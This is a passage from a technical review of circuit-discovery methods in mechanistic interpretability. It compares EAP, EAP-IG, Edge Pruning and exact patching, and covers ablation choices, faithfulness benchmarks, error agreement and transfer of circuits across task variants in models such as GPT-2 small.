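The evidence is stronger for ordinary models under zero ablation. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) added a penalty to DiscoGP for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both scored 100% but shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 expected by chance. They found similar pairs on the other tasks they tried and in Pythia-160M.

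Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many distinct mechanisms for the task, which share few edges and are all active in normal use. Their experiments show only that each set of edges is sufficient for the task when all other edges are set to zero. The optimiser could have built some of these circuits, and the model may not normally use them.

Their smallest circuit illustrates that worry. It has three edges, running from the embedding to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It chooses the right name 86.7% of the time, even though Wang and colleagues identified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which pushes the full model away from the right name. The circuit has no edges into the head's query or key, so the head must attend equally to all positions. The head probably lowers the logit of every name it reads, and lowers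 the repeated name's logit twice as much, which leaves the right name ahead. If so, the circuit solves IOI by counting names, and the head does something different in the full model. Removing any two of the edges from the full model cut its accuracy to about 31%, so they matter there too, but that doesn't show that they do the same job.

The training loss affects how much circuits vary between random seeds. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning on IOI with its usual KL loss, the least similar pair of circuits from different seeds had a Jaccard index of 0.34. With a loss based only on the task's answer, the minimum was 0.06. Apparently, fewer circuits satisfy a loss that requires matching the whole output, which is a good reason to keep the KL loss.

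Bhaskar and colleagues removed each edge of a circuit in turn, from both the circuit and the full model, and compared the effects. On all four tasks, the edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. Some edges mattered slightly to the circuit but not at all to the model. This check covers only edges already in the circuit, so it can't reveal important ones that training left out, but it would detect a circuit made mostly of edges the model doesn't need. Bhaskar and colleagues advise using the full model to confirm any finding from a circuit, and warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation.

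### Masks compared with scores

Scoring edges is far faster than learning masks. With 200 prompts, EAP took 21 seconds and Edge Pruning took about 46 minutes. One EAP ranking also gives circuits of every size, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues trained new masks for each sparsity target. Each of their CodeLlama runs took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours.

The extra compute doesn't always give a better circuit. Geng and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC with Edge-SP, another method that trains a mask over edges, using 30 runs per task and circuits of equal size. On unseen IOI prompts, EAP-IG's circuits gave the full model's answer 98.1% of the time, compared with 85.6% for Edge-SP's. The two were almost equal on Greater-Than, and Edge-SP did slightly better on Docstring. Edge-SP had at most 300 updates, a tenth of what Edge Pruning used on GPT-2, so it may have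 needed more training. Still, the result is a reason to run EAP-IG as a baseline before training masks.

**Reproducibility.** EAP gives the same scores every time on the same prompts, while the results of mask training also depend on the random seed. Over 12 seeds, Bhaskar and colleagues found that Edge Pruning's circuits were consistently sparse and faithful, but the Jaccard index between pairs was usually 0.5 to 0.7, so two circuits of equal size would share about 67% to 82% of their edges. DiscoGP's circuits varied much more when Chen and colleagues ran it on IOI with 20 seeds and no overlap penalty. The circuits averaged 987 edges, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

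However, a repeatable calculation can still give unstable results. Chen and colleagues found that changing only the names in the IOI prompts changed EAP's circuits. ACDC's circuits changed when the search visited the heads of each layer in a different order.

**Sensitivity to the discovery set.** Both approaches miss whatever the counterfactual leaves unchanged, but a narrow dataset affects them differently. If two strategies work equally well on the discovery set, EAP still measures the one the model uses, because it takes its gradients from the intact model. A mask can keep the edges for either strategy, as in the simplified IOI task, and the size penalty favours the simpler one. Masks also have a trainable number for every edge, so they can overfit a few hundred prompts. Adding prompts reduces overfitting but doesn't remove a shortcut that works on all of them. Removing it requires prompts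 on which the shortcut fails, such as sentences with two men or two women.

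## Testing the circuit on the task it was found on

A circuit can score well on its discovery set by relying on accidents of those particular prompts. The basic check is to test it on new prompts from the same source:

1. Hold back some prompts before the search. If the method has settings to choose, such as a threshold or a number of edges, choose them on one held-back set and report the scores on another.
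2. Decide what to put in place of everything outside the circuit.
3. Measure faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes, since the better of two methods at 100 edges may be the worse one at 1,000.
4. Compare the circuit with a baseline, such as random circuits of the same size.

### How the ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit depends on how they ran the test. They removed whole heads instead of edges and replaced each head's output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. They also kept each circuit head only at the token positions where they thought it did its work. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed these choices and measured the same circuit again:

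- Removing edges instead of heads raised the score well above 100%, to an average of nearly 150%.
- Using values from a single three-name prompt instead of an average, which researchers call resample ablation, lowered the score. The drop was statistically significant for heads but not for edges.
- Treating all token positions alike lowered it.
- Averaging over more three-name prompts raised it.
- Prompts that name the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave") scored higher than prompts that name the recipient first.

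Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, so removing edges tests their claim better than removing heads. Removing only heads keeps every connection among the remaining heads, including some outside the circuit, such as the direct ones from the previous token heads to the name movers. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges when the circuit is made of edges, and treating each position separately when the circuit specifies positions.

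A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt (75% and 200%) gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and averaging the percentages instead gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

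The choice of ablation also determines what the circuit has to do. Under zero ablation, an IOI circuit must include the components that make the model expect a name. Replacing activations with their averages over similar prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

In the Tracr model that calculates the share of x's, one edge carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods against the circuit that zero ablation requires, even though the methods used or approximated resample ablation, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues matched the ablations and made all three methods work on edges. All three then recovered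 the circuit perfectly, including one based on a gradient approximation, so the earlier failure came from the test rather than the approximation.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Their software library therefore runs six checks on a circuit instead of giving a single score.

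### Optimal ablation

Replacing a component's output can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes information the model needs, while spoofing inserts false information. For example, if the replacement values come from the "Sally gave" prompt, later components lose the signal that "John" occurred twice and may also receive a conflicting signal about Sally. A test of a component's importance should measure the effect of deletion and as little of the effect of spoofing as possible.

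Their solution is to replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M_a(x), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M_a(x) is its output with the component fixed at the constant a, L is the loss between the two, and E is the average over prompts. Gradient descent finds the constant, usually starting from the component's mean.

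Li and Janson prove that no other method that ignores the prompt can cause a smaller loss. Such a method inserts either a constant or a random value. The expected loss from random values is an average of the losses from constants, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not counterfactual ablation, because a matched counterfactual still carries information about the original prompt.

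For the median head or MLP block on IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, the rest of the loss under the older methods was spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for the other methods.

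This makes a circuit's low score more likely to come from something the circuit lacks, rather than from misleading values. Optimal ablation also works on tasks with no natural counterfactual. However, its constants are trained, so they can perform part of the task, at least the part that is the same on every prompt. Researchers should fit them on the discovery set and measure faithfulness on other prompts.

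### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues fixed as many of these choices as they could so that they could compare discovery methods on the same test. Their benchmark uses counterfactual ablation throughout, with a fixed counterfactual for each prompt. It covers IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, a set of school science questions split into Easy and Challenge parts. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Each is tested only on the tasks it does well enough, which for GPT-2 small means only IOI.

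Researchers search for circuits on a training set, tune on a validation set and try the circuits out on a public test set. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for the leaderboard. Its IOI prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test sets.

Each method produces circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Plotting faithfulness f against the proportion of edges k gives a curve, from which the benchmark takes two measures:

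- The integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫ f dk, is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards edges that help the model get the right answer, even if the circuit overshoots the full model.
- The integrated circuit-model distance, CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and overshooting costs as much as falling short.

CMD is therefore the better measure of how well a circuit explains the model. This table gives it for some of the methods:

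| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | Not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (a learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Not run |

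Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with interpolated inputs does best on average on both measures. Its lead over plain EAP on CMD is small, with an average of 0.07 against 0.08 over the eleven combinations of model and task, and comes entirely from IOI in Qwen-2.5. The advantage is clearer on CPR, where EAP-IG beat EAP in all eleven combinations on the private test set.

Exact patching did worse than EAP on Qwen-2.5, even though EAP only approximates it. Exact patching used fewer prompts and scored each edge separately, and both may have contributed. Mueller and colleagues also found that circuits did better when the search used counterfactual ablation, as the test does. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.28 with mean values and 0.29 with optimal values.

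Both measures give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with more than 20% of the edges account for 80% of the area, and circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for less than 1%. The random circuits' CMD of 0.75 is what a method would get if its circuits recovered nothing even with half of the edges. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness up to 2% of the edges (about 650 in GPT-2 small) and perfect faithfulness from 5% up would have a CMD of 0.034, about the same as EAP-IG's on IOI. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence that the small circuits people usually want to study are faithful, and researchers should look at the whole curve.

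### Later entries on the leaderboard

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark's private test set. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits.

Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a run of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. The averaged scores gave the highest CPR in all three combinations of model and task they tried. On IOI in GPT-2 small, for example, the CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. The CMD was no better than EAP-IG's on IOI, but it was better on the colour questions with Qwen-2.5, at 0.04 compared with 0.08.

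Nikankin and colleagues combined their bootstrap filter with two changes to how they chose edges. They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, and they replaced greedy construction with integer linear programming, which searches for the best combination of edges given their scores. The resulting circuits had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen-2.5. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1, the CMD was 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. That task has only 110 training prompts and 50 private test prompts, so its results are noisy.

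Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the embedding to the output instead of single edges. Their method matched the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02), but its CMD on the same task in Qwen-2.5 was 0.57.

A method can do well on CPR and badly on CMD. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method, JuntaLearner, with another called MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task (counting addition and subtraction separately). MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. MAttr's average CMD works out at about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. These circuits consist of components, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of edge circuits, but 0.92 is a poor result when random edge circuits score about 0.7.

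### Testing a circuit as a hypothesis

A benchmark ranks methods but doesn't say whether any particular circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should do as well as the model. On a random prompt, the chance that the circuit scores higher than the model should be between 40% and 60%.
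- **Independence.** Without the circuit, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task. Its scores should therefore be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores on the same prompts.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. The test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and measures the change in score. It repeats this thousands of times to find how much an irrelevant edge matters. An edge in the circuit is unnecessary if the test can reject the idea that removing it has a larger effect than removing at least 90% of the irrelevant ones.

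The tests covered six published circuits. Two came from compiled Tracr models, and researchers had found the other four by hand. The induction circuit completes repeated text. For example, if "Dursley" appeared earlier in the text, the circuit completes "Durs" with "ley".

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
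| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Apart from the compiled circuits, the two that passed at least one test come from very small transformers, while the IOI and Greater-Than circuits come from GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit without making either circuit less faithful.

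Equivalence is a strict test. A circuit that reproduces 95% of the logit difference on every prompt would fail it, because it would always score slightly lower than the model. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant difference or dependence, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests would miss a real one.

They therefore also compared the circuits with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. Knocking out any of the four hand-found circuits also did more damage than knocking out the same number of random edges from the rest of the model.

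However, the damage a knockout causes can be misleading. When knocked-out values were replaced with those from a counterfactual prompt, knocking out the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This may be because a complete knockout leaves the model running normally on the counterfactual prompt, while a partial one mixes signals from two prompts. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation.

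### What averages hide

A circuit can match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and falling short on others. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The outliers probably come from prompts where the model's logit difference is close to zero, since that difference is the denominator of the percentage.

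uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which circuits do worst. They paired 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 patch prompts, which supply the values outside the circuit, and calculated the KL divergence between the model and the circuit for all million pairs:

| Circuit | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
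| IOI | 5.15 | 7.99 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 6.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 3.77 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the worst IOI case, the clean prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". The dataset has eight possible objects, but four of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss and two a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. The other four involved a basketball, so romance can't be the whole explanation. The patch prompt also mattered, since the same one appeared in five of the ten pairs.

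A high divergence doesn't always mean a wrong answer. In two of those ten IOI pairs, the circuit still ranked the right name first. On Greater-Than, the circuit's top answer matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases. Most of these cases used the year 1694, which leaves only 95 to 99 as valid answers. Their patch prompts had a year ending in 01, which allows nearly any answer.

Pairing prompts at random makes the test harder than the one the circuits were built for, because the place and object can change along with the names. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso changed only the names, the mean divergence on IOI fell from 5.15 to 0.59. But the worst case was still nearly 9, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. On the worst prompts, the circuit confidently repeated the giver's name or produced a name from the patch prompt.

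About a thousand prompts are enough to check the bad cases. With 1,049 independently drawn prompts, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. No sample is guaranteed to include the worst case.

### Whether circuits reproduce the model's errors

A circuit that always gave the right answer would agree with an accurate model almost all the time, but it couldn't explain any of the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the test prompts into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, and measures how often the circuit gives the model's exact answer in each group.

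On IOI, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The researchers tested circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the others. With mean ablation, the results were:

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found by hand (Wang and colleagues) | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
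| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (three seeds) | 256–268 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The task has only two possible answers, so the hand-found circuit gave the right name on 84.8% of the prompts that the model got wrong. The circuit performs the task better than the model it is meant to explain, and its faithfulness score of 0.96 does not show this.

Gradient error can't be the only cause, because the hand-found circuit and ACDC's both missed more than 80% of the errors, and neither relied on gradients. EAP-IG, which does rely on gradients, missed the fewest. But its circuit contained 20% of the model's edges, 16 times as many as ACDC's, so this doesn't show that EAP-IG is better at equal size. The search objective isn't an obvious cause either, because ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all searched for circuits that matched the model's full output rather than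 the right answer.

The choice of ablation changed the figures, but error agreement stayed far below agreement on the other prompts. With resample ablation, error agreement was 40.6% for the hand-found circuit, 24.8% for ACDC, 51.4% for EAP-IG and 17.6% for Edge Pruning, while agreement on the other prompts fell to between 91% and 98%. With optimal ablation, error agreement ranged from 8.1% to 44.0%.

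Results on Docstring were more mixed. The task has 14 possible answers, and the model is wrong on 35% of prompts. With mean ablation, the hand-found circuit of eight heads matched 77.1% of the model's right answers and 35.8% of its errors. EAP-IG's circuit of 500 edges matched 65.6% and 69.4%. A circuit can therefore reproduce errors as well as right answers, though this one was mediocre at both.

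**More errors in the discovery set.** Only about 1% of the IOI discovery prompts were errors, so they may have had too little influence on the searches. Zhang and colleagues reran ACDC with the errors given half the total weight. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on the model's right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because errors are so rare, the new circuit would match the model less often overall. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would reproduce about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer right answers. With a discovery set of 500 errors and 500 right answers, agreement was 44.2% on errors and 91.4% on right answers.

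Errors are common in some tasks. Gemma-2 got 38% of the ARC Challenge discovery set wrong, yet an EAP-IG circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its errors.

**Close decisions.** Models often make mistakes when two answers have nearly equal logits, and a small inaccuracy in the circuit can then change the answer. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a prompt that the model got right by a margin within 0.1 logits of the error's. On IOI, this hardly narrowed the gap for the hand-found circuit, which agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched right answers and 14.8% of the errors. For EAP-IG, the gap narrowed from 57 to 40 percentage points.

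The matching mattered more on ARC Challenge in Llama-3.1. For the circuit with 2% of the edges, agreement on right answers was 80.0% overall but 46.7% on the matched prompts, lower than the 54.9% for errors. That circuit was bad at close decisions, whether the answer was right or wrong. For Gemma-2 on ARC Easy, gaps of 15 to 21 points between right answers and errors remained after matching in circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges.

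### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add to the hand-found IOI circuit, to find out what it lacked. They considered 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position, used gradients to pick promising ones, and then measured the effects of those exactly. A circuit scored higher if it reproduced more of the full model's errors, and lower if it had more added heads or stopped agreeing with the model on prompts the model got right.

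The final version had 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, it raised agreement on the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, or 137 more of the 225 errors. Agreement on the model's right answers fell by 0.41 percentage points, or 106 prompts. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, it fell by 0.85 points.

Two comparisons suggest that the particular heads matter. Random additions with the same structure reached between 17.3% and 41.3%. Adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name, which makes errors more likely in general, reached only 20.4% with the same loss of right answers. The chosen additions also raised error agreement under resample ablation, from 40.9% to 60.9%.

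The researchers then traced the errors that the added heads produce partly to the object in the sentence. In one prompt, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, but the model answers "Courtney". Information about the object changes what the S-Inhibition heads send to the name movers, which then attend more to the repeated name. Patching this changed signal into the original circuit made it give the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. Replacing the object information with that from a "snack" prompt restored the right answer on 107 of them. When the researchers held the S-Inhibition outputs fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared.

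A second effect begins when five first-layer heads change how the model represents the right name. Later in the model, the name movers retrieve that name less strongly and the negative name movers retrieve it more strongly. Patching in only the changed keys at that name reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

The original account of IOI gives the object no role, since the task is only to work out which name occurs once. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* also found, using a completely different method, that the circuit's worst failures cluster on certain objects. The object therefore probably affects the computation, though neither study identifies which of its properties matters. The repaired circuit has 89 combinations of head and position instead of 26, and it still misses a quarter of the errors.

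### What a good score supports

A faithfulness score supports a claim about one circuit, one source of prompts and one ablation. The ACDC circuit above was tested on new IOI prompts from the same templates, with all other edges taking their values from three-name prompts. The results support the claim that, under these conditions, 402 edges are enough to give GPT-2 small's answer on 91.5% of the prompts the model gets right and 24.8% of those it gets wrong. The claim that ACDC found how GPT-2 small does IOI goes much further than this evidence.

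Each stronger claim needs its own test. To show that the model uses these edges, researchers have to damage them in the full model and compare the result with damage to other edges. A claim that the circuit includes everything important requires evidence that the rest of the model can't do the task, and a claim that every edge is necessary requires removing the edges one at a time. Explaining individual answers also requires the circuit to agree with the model on each prompt, with the model's errors counted separately.

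A low score can have causes other than the gradient approximation. The most direct check is to compare the circuit with one of the same size found by exact patching, as Hanna and colleagues did on IOI. If the exact-patching circuit does clearly better, the linearisation error is probably responsible. If it fails in the same way, the cause is more likely to be the prompts, the ablation, the size of the circuit or the practice of scoring edges one at a time.

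## Testing the circuit on changed inputs

New prompts from the same templates can reveal that a circuit overfits its discovery set, but they leave the wording, length and kind of content almost unchanged. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuits across larger changes:

1. Write several variants of a task, and compare only variants that differ in one respect.
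2. Split each variant's prompts into a discovery set and a test set.
3. Find a separate circuit on each variant, using the same method and keeping the same share of edges.
4. Test every circuit on every variant in its group.
5. Compare each transferred circuit with the target variant's own circuit, and count a failure only if the gap is larger than a noise floor.

For a circuit C_i found on variant i and tested on variant j, the gap is

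shortfall(i→j) = f(C_j, j) − f(C_i, j)

where f is faithfulness. Both terms use the same test prompts. Comparing one circuit's scores on two variants would confuse a bad circuit with a variant on which every circuit scores low.

Rai and colleagues set a noise floor for each variant by drawing two bootstrap samples from its 200 test prompts, scoring the variant's own circuit on both and recording the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. They counted a transfer as a failure only if its shortfall exceeded the floors of both variants. The median floor was 5.6 points, where 100 points is a faithfulness of 1.

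These floors account for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the discovery prompts. Circuits from two halves of the same variant had a Jaccard index of only 0.58, so a second search could have produced a different circuit with a different score. Some of the failures below may come from an unlucky discovery set.

### Results for 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, with 600 discovery prompts for each variant:

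- **IOI** (7 variants). The prompts have two or three people, an extra sentence in the middle, either order of names, the passive voice, or letters instead of names ("Person X and Person Y").
- **Entity binding** (17 variants). The prompt says which object is in each box, for example medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model must name the object in one of them. The variants change the number of boxes, the position of the box in question, the punctuation or the labels.
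- **Arithmetic** (5 variants). The model adds two or three numbers, with the sum in symbols or in one of three verbal phrasings.
- **Sequence completion** (3 variants). The model continues a repeated list of names, and the variants differ in how far back it has to look to find the right continuation.

They searched with EAP-IG and kept 5% of the edges, which is about 1,600 in GPT-2 small and tens of thousands in the two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This table counts the pairs by whether the circuits transferred:

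| Task | Models | Both directions | One direction | Neither direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | All three | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | Qwen, Llama | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | Llama | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | All three | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, but 101 of the 136 come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred in both directions.

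The largest drops came from changing which box the question asks about. When Qwen was tested on prompts about the eighth of eight boxes, the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.93 and the circuit found on first-box prompts scored 0.27. (The paper's text describes this as one circuit falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but its full results give the first-box circuit 0.80 on its own prompts.) The eighth-box circuit transferred to first-box prompts, scoring 1.22. Transfer weakened steadily as the positions moved apart. The overlap between circuits also fell, from a Jaccard index of 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

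Some failures in the table are smaller. In arithmetic, where the noise floors were only 1.3 to 3.1 points, two of the five pairs count as one-way even though no shortfall was larger than about 3 points. For most purposes, a circuit that scores 0.97 where another scores 1.00 has transferred well.

Measuring transfer by shortfall also favors circuits that score above the full model. On Qwen's third-box prompts, the eighth-box circuit scored 0.96 and the third-box circuit scored 1.08. This 12-point shortfall counts as a failed transfer, although 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1. Using the distance from 1 instead would remove this pair from the seven that failed in both directions. For two more of the seven, the shortfall in one direction exceeded the noise floor by less than 2 points.

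Circuits failed most consistently when transferred between names and letters in IOI, in both directions and in all three models. However, the letter prompts differ in more than vocabulary. They end with "Person X gave a drink to Person", so the word "Person" comes before the answer and before both candidates. Heads that continue repeated text could therefore contribute in a way they can't with ordinary names.

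### Three explanations of a failed transfer

A circuit can fail on a new variant for at least three reasons:

- The gradient misranked some edges, so the circuit lacks parts that the model uses on both variants.
- The discovery set never exercised part of the mechanism, or the counterfactual left that part unchanged.
- The model uses a different mechanism on the new variant.

Each explanation calls for a different control:

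| Explanation | Control | Where researchers ran it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misranked edges | Exact patching on the same prompts | Rai and colleagues, on 6 of the 136 pairs, all IOI in GPT-2 small |
| Narrow discovery set | A new search on a pool of variants, at the same circuit size | Rai and colleagues, mainly on pairs of tasks, in all three models |
| Different mechanism | Interventions in the full model on each kind of prompt | Bayat Makou and colleagues, in Pythia models and small purpose-built transformers |

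Before running any of these controls, a researcher should check that the target variant's own circuit works. Of the 59 circuits Rai and colleagues found with plain EAP, 17 scored below 0.3 on their own variant, including four that scored zero or less. Comparing two such circuits gives no evidence about the model's mechanism. All 69 EAP-IG circuits scored above 0.3, with a median of 0.90.

The model also has to be able to do the task. GPT-2 small was right on only 60.8% of the three-person IOI prompts and 68.4% of those with an extra sentence, so a drop on these prompts may partly reflect their difficulty.

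### Repeating the search with exact patching

On IOI in GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues also found circuits by exact patching, again keeping 5% of the edges. Each cell below gives the transferred circuit's score first and the target variant's own circuit second:

| Found on → tested on | EAP-IG | Exact patching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names → letters | 0.56, 0.83 | 0.62, 0.90 |
| Letters → names | 0.60, 0.73 | 0.65, 0.94 |
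| Recipient first → giver first | 0.52, 0.85 | 0.54, 0.94 |
| Giver first → recipient first | 0.55, 0.59 | 0.93, 0.87 |
| Extra sentence → ordinary | 0.55, 0.73 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Recipient first → passive | 0.49, 0.52 | 0.60, 1.02 |

Exact patching also produces the failures between names and letters and the one-way transfer between the two name orders, so gradient error can't explain either result.

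The EAP-IG circuit found on prompts with the extra sentence, however, fell 18 points short on ordinary prompts. The exact-patching circuit from the same prompts did as well as the circuit found on ordinary prompts, so the EAP-IG circuit's failure probably came from the gradient.

Gradient error can also hide a failed transfer. With EAP-IG, the recipient-first circuit seemed to transfer to the passive, but only because the passive variant's own circuit was poor. With exact patching, the shortfall was 42 points. (The passive variant, "John was given a drink by", makes Mary the giver, so it changes the roles as well as the grammar. The answer is still the name that occurs once.)

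Another sign of misranking is that the EAP-IG circuit found on giver-first prompts beat four other variants' own circuits on those variants' prompts. On prompts with an extra sentence, for example, it scored 0.89, while the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.56. The search on those prompts had evidently missed useful edges that the giver-first search found. A researcher who looked only for circuits that transfer poorly would overlook this.

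Exact patching still scores edges one at a time and depends on the same counterfactual, so it isn't a complete control. Because exact patching takes so much compute, the other 130 pairs have only gradient-based results.

### Searching on a pool of variants

If a discovery set was too narrow, adding the missing kind of prompt should repair the circuit. Adding those prompts does repair it, but it does so even when they need a different mechanism.

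Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing whole tasks. In Llama, a circuit found on arithmetic scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit found on entity binding scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found on a half-and-half mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, matching or beating each task's own circuit.

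Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search had mostly combined the two circuits, which it could easily do because it kept tens of thousands of edges.

The mixed circuit covered both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine with plain EAP. In one of the exceptions, the EAP circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues tried exact patching on only one pair, IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small. The mixed circuit again covered both tasks, scoring 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion. Gradient error therefore doesn't explain why one circuit can cover two tasks.

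A pooled circuit that works on every variant shows that one set of edges is enough for all of them, but not that the model does the same thing on each. Keeping the prompts and changing the counterfactual can show whether the original discovery set hid part of the mechanism. If the missing edges now score highly, the model was using them all along. IOI's induction heads were found this way, when unrelated names replaced swapped ones. Finding a neuron that stays off on every discovery prompt, however, requires new prompts.

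Pooling can also fail when one kind of prompt dominates. Rai and colleagues describe their basic IOI set as a pool of both name orders. The exact-patching circuit from this set scored 0.95 on giver-first prompts but only 0.57 on recipient-first prompts. The circuit found on recipient-first prompts alone scored 0.87 on them. In GPT-2 small, each circuit's score on the pooled test set was within 0.03 of its giver-first score. Giver-first prompts therefore seem to have influenced the pooled results most, either because there were more of them or because they had larger logit differences.

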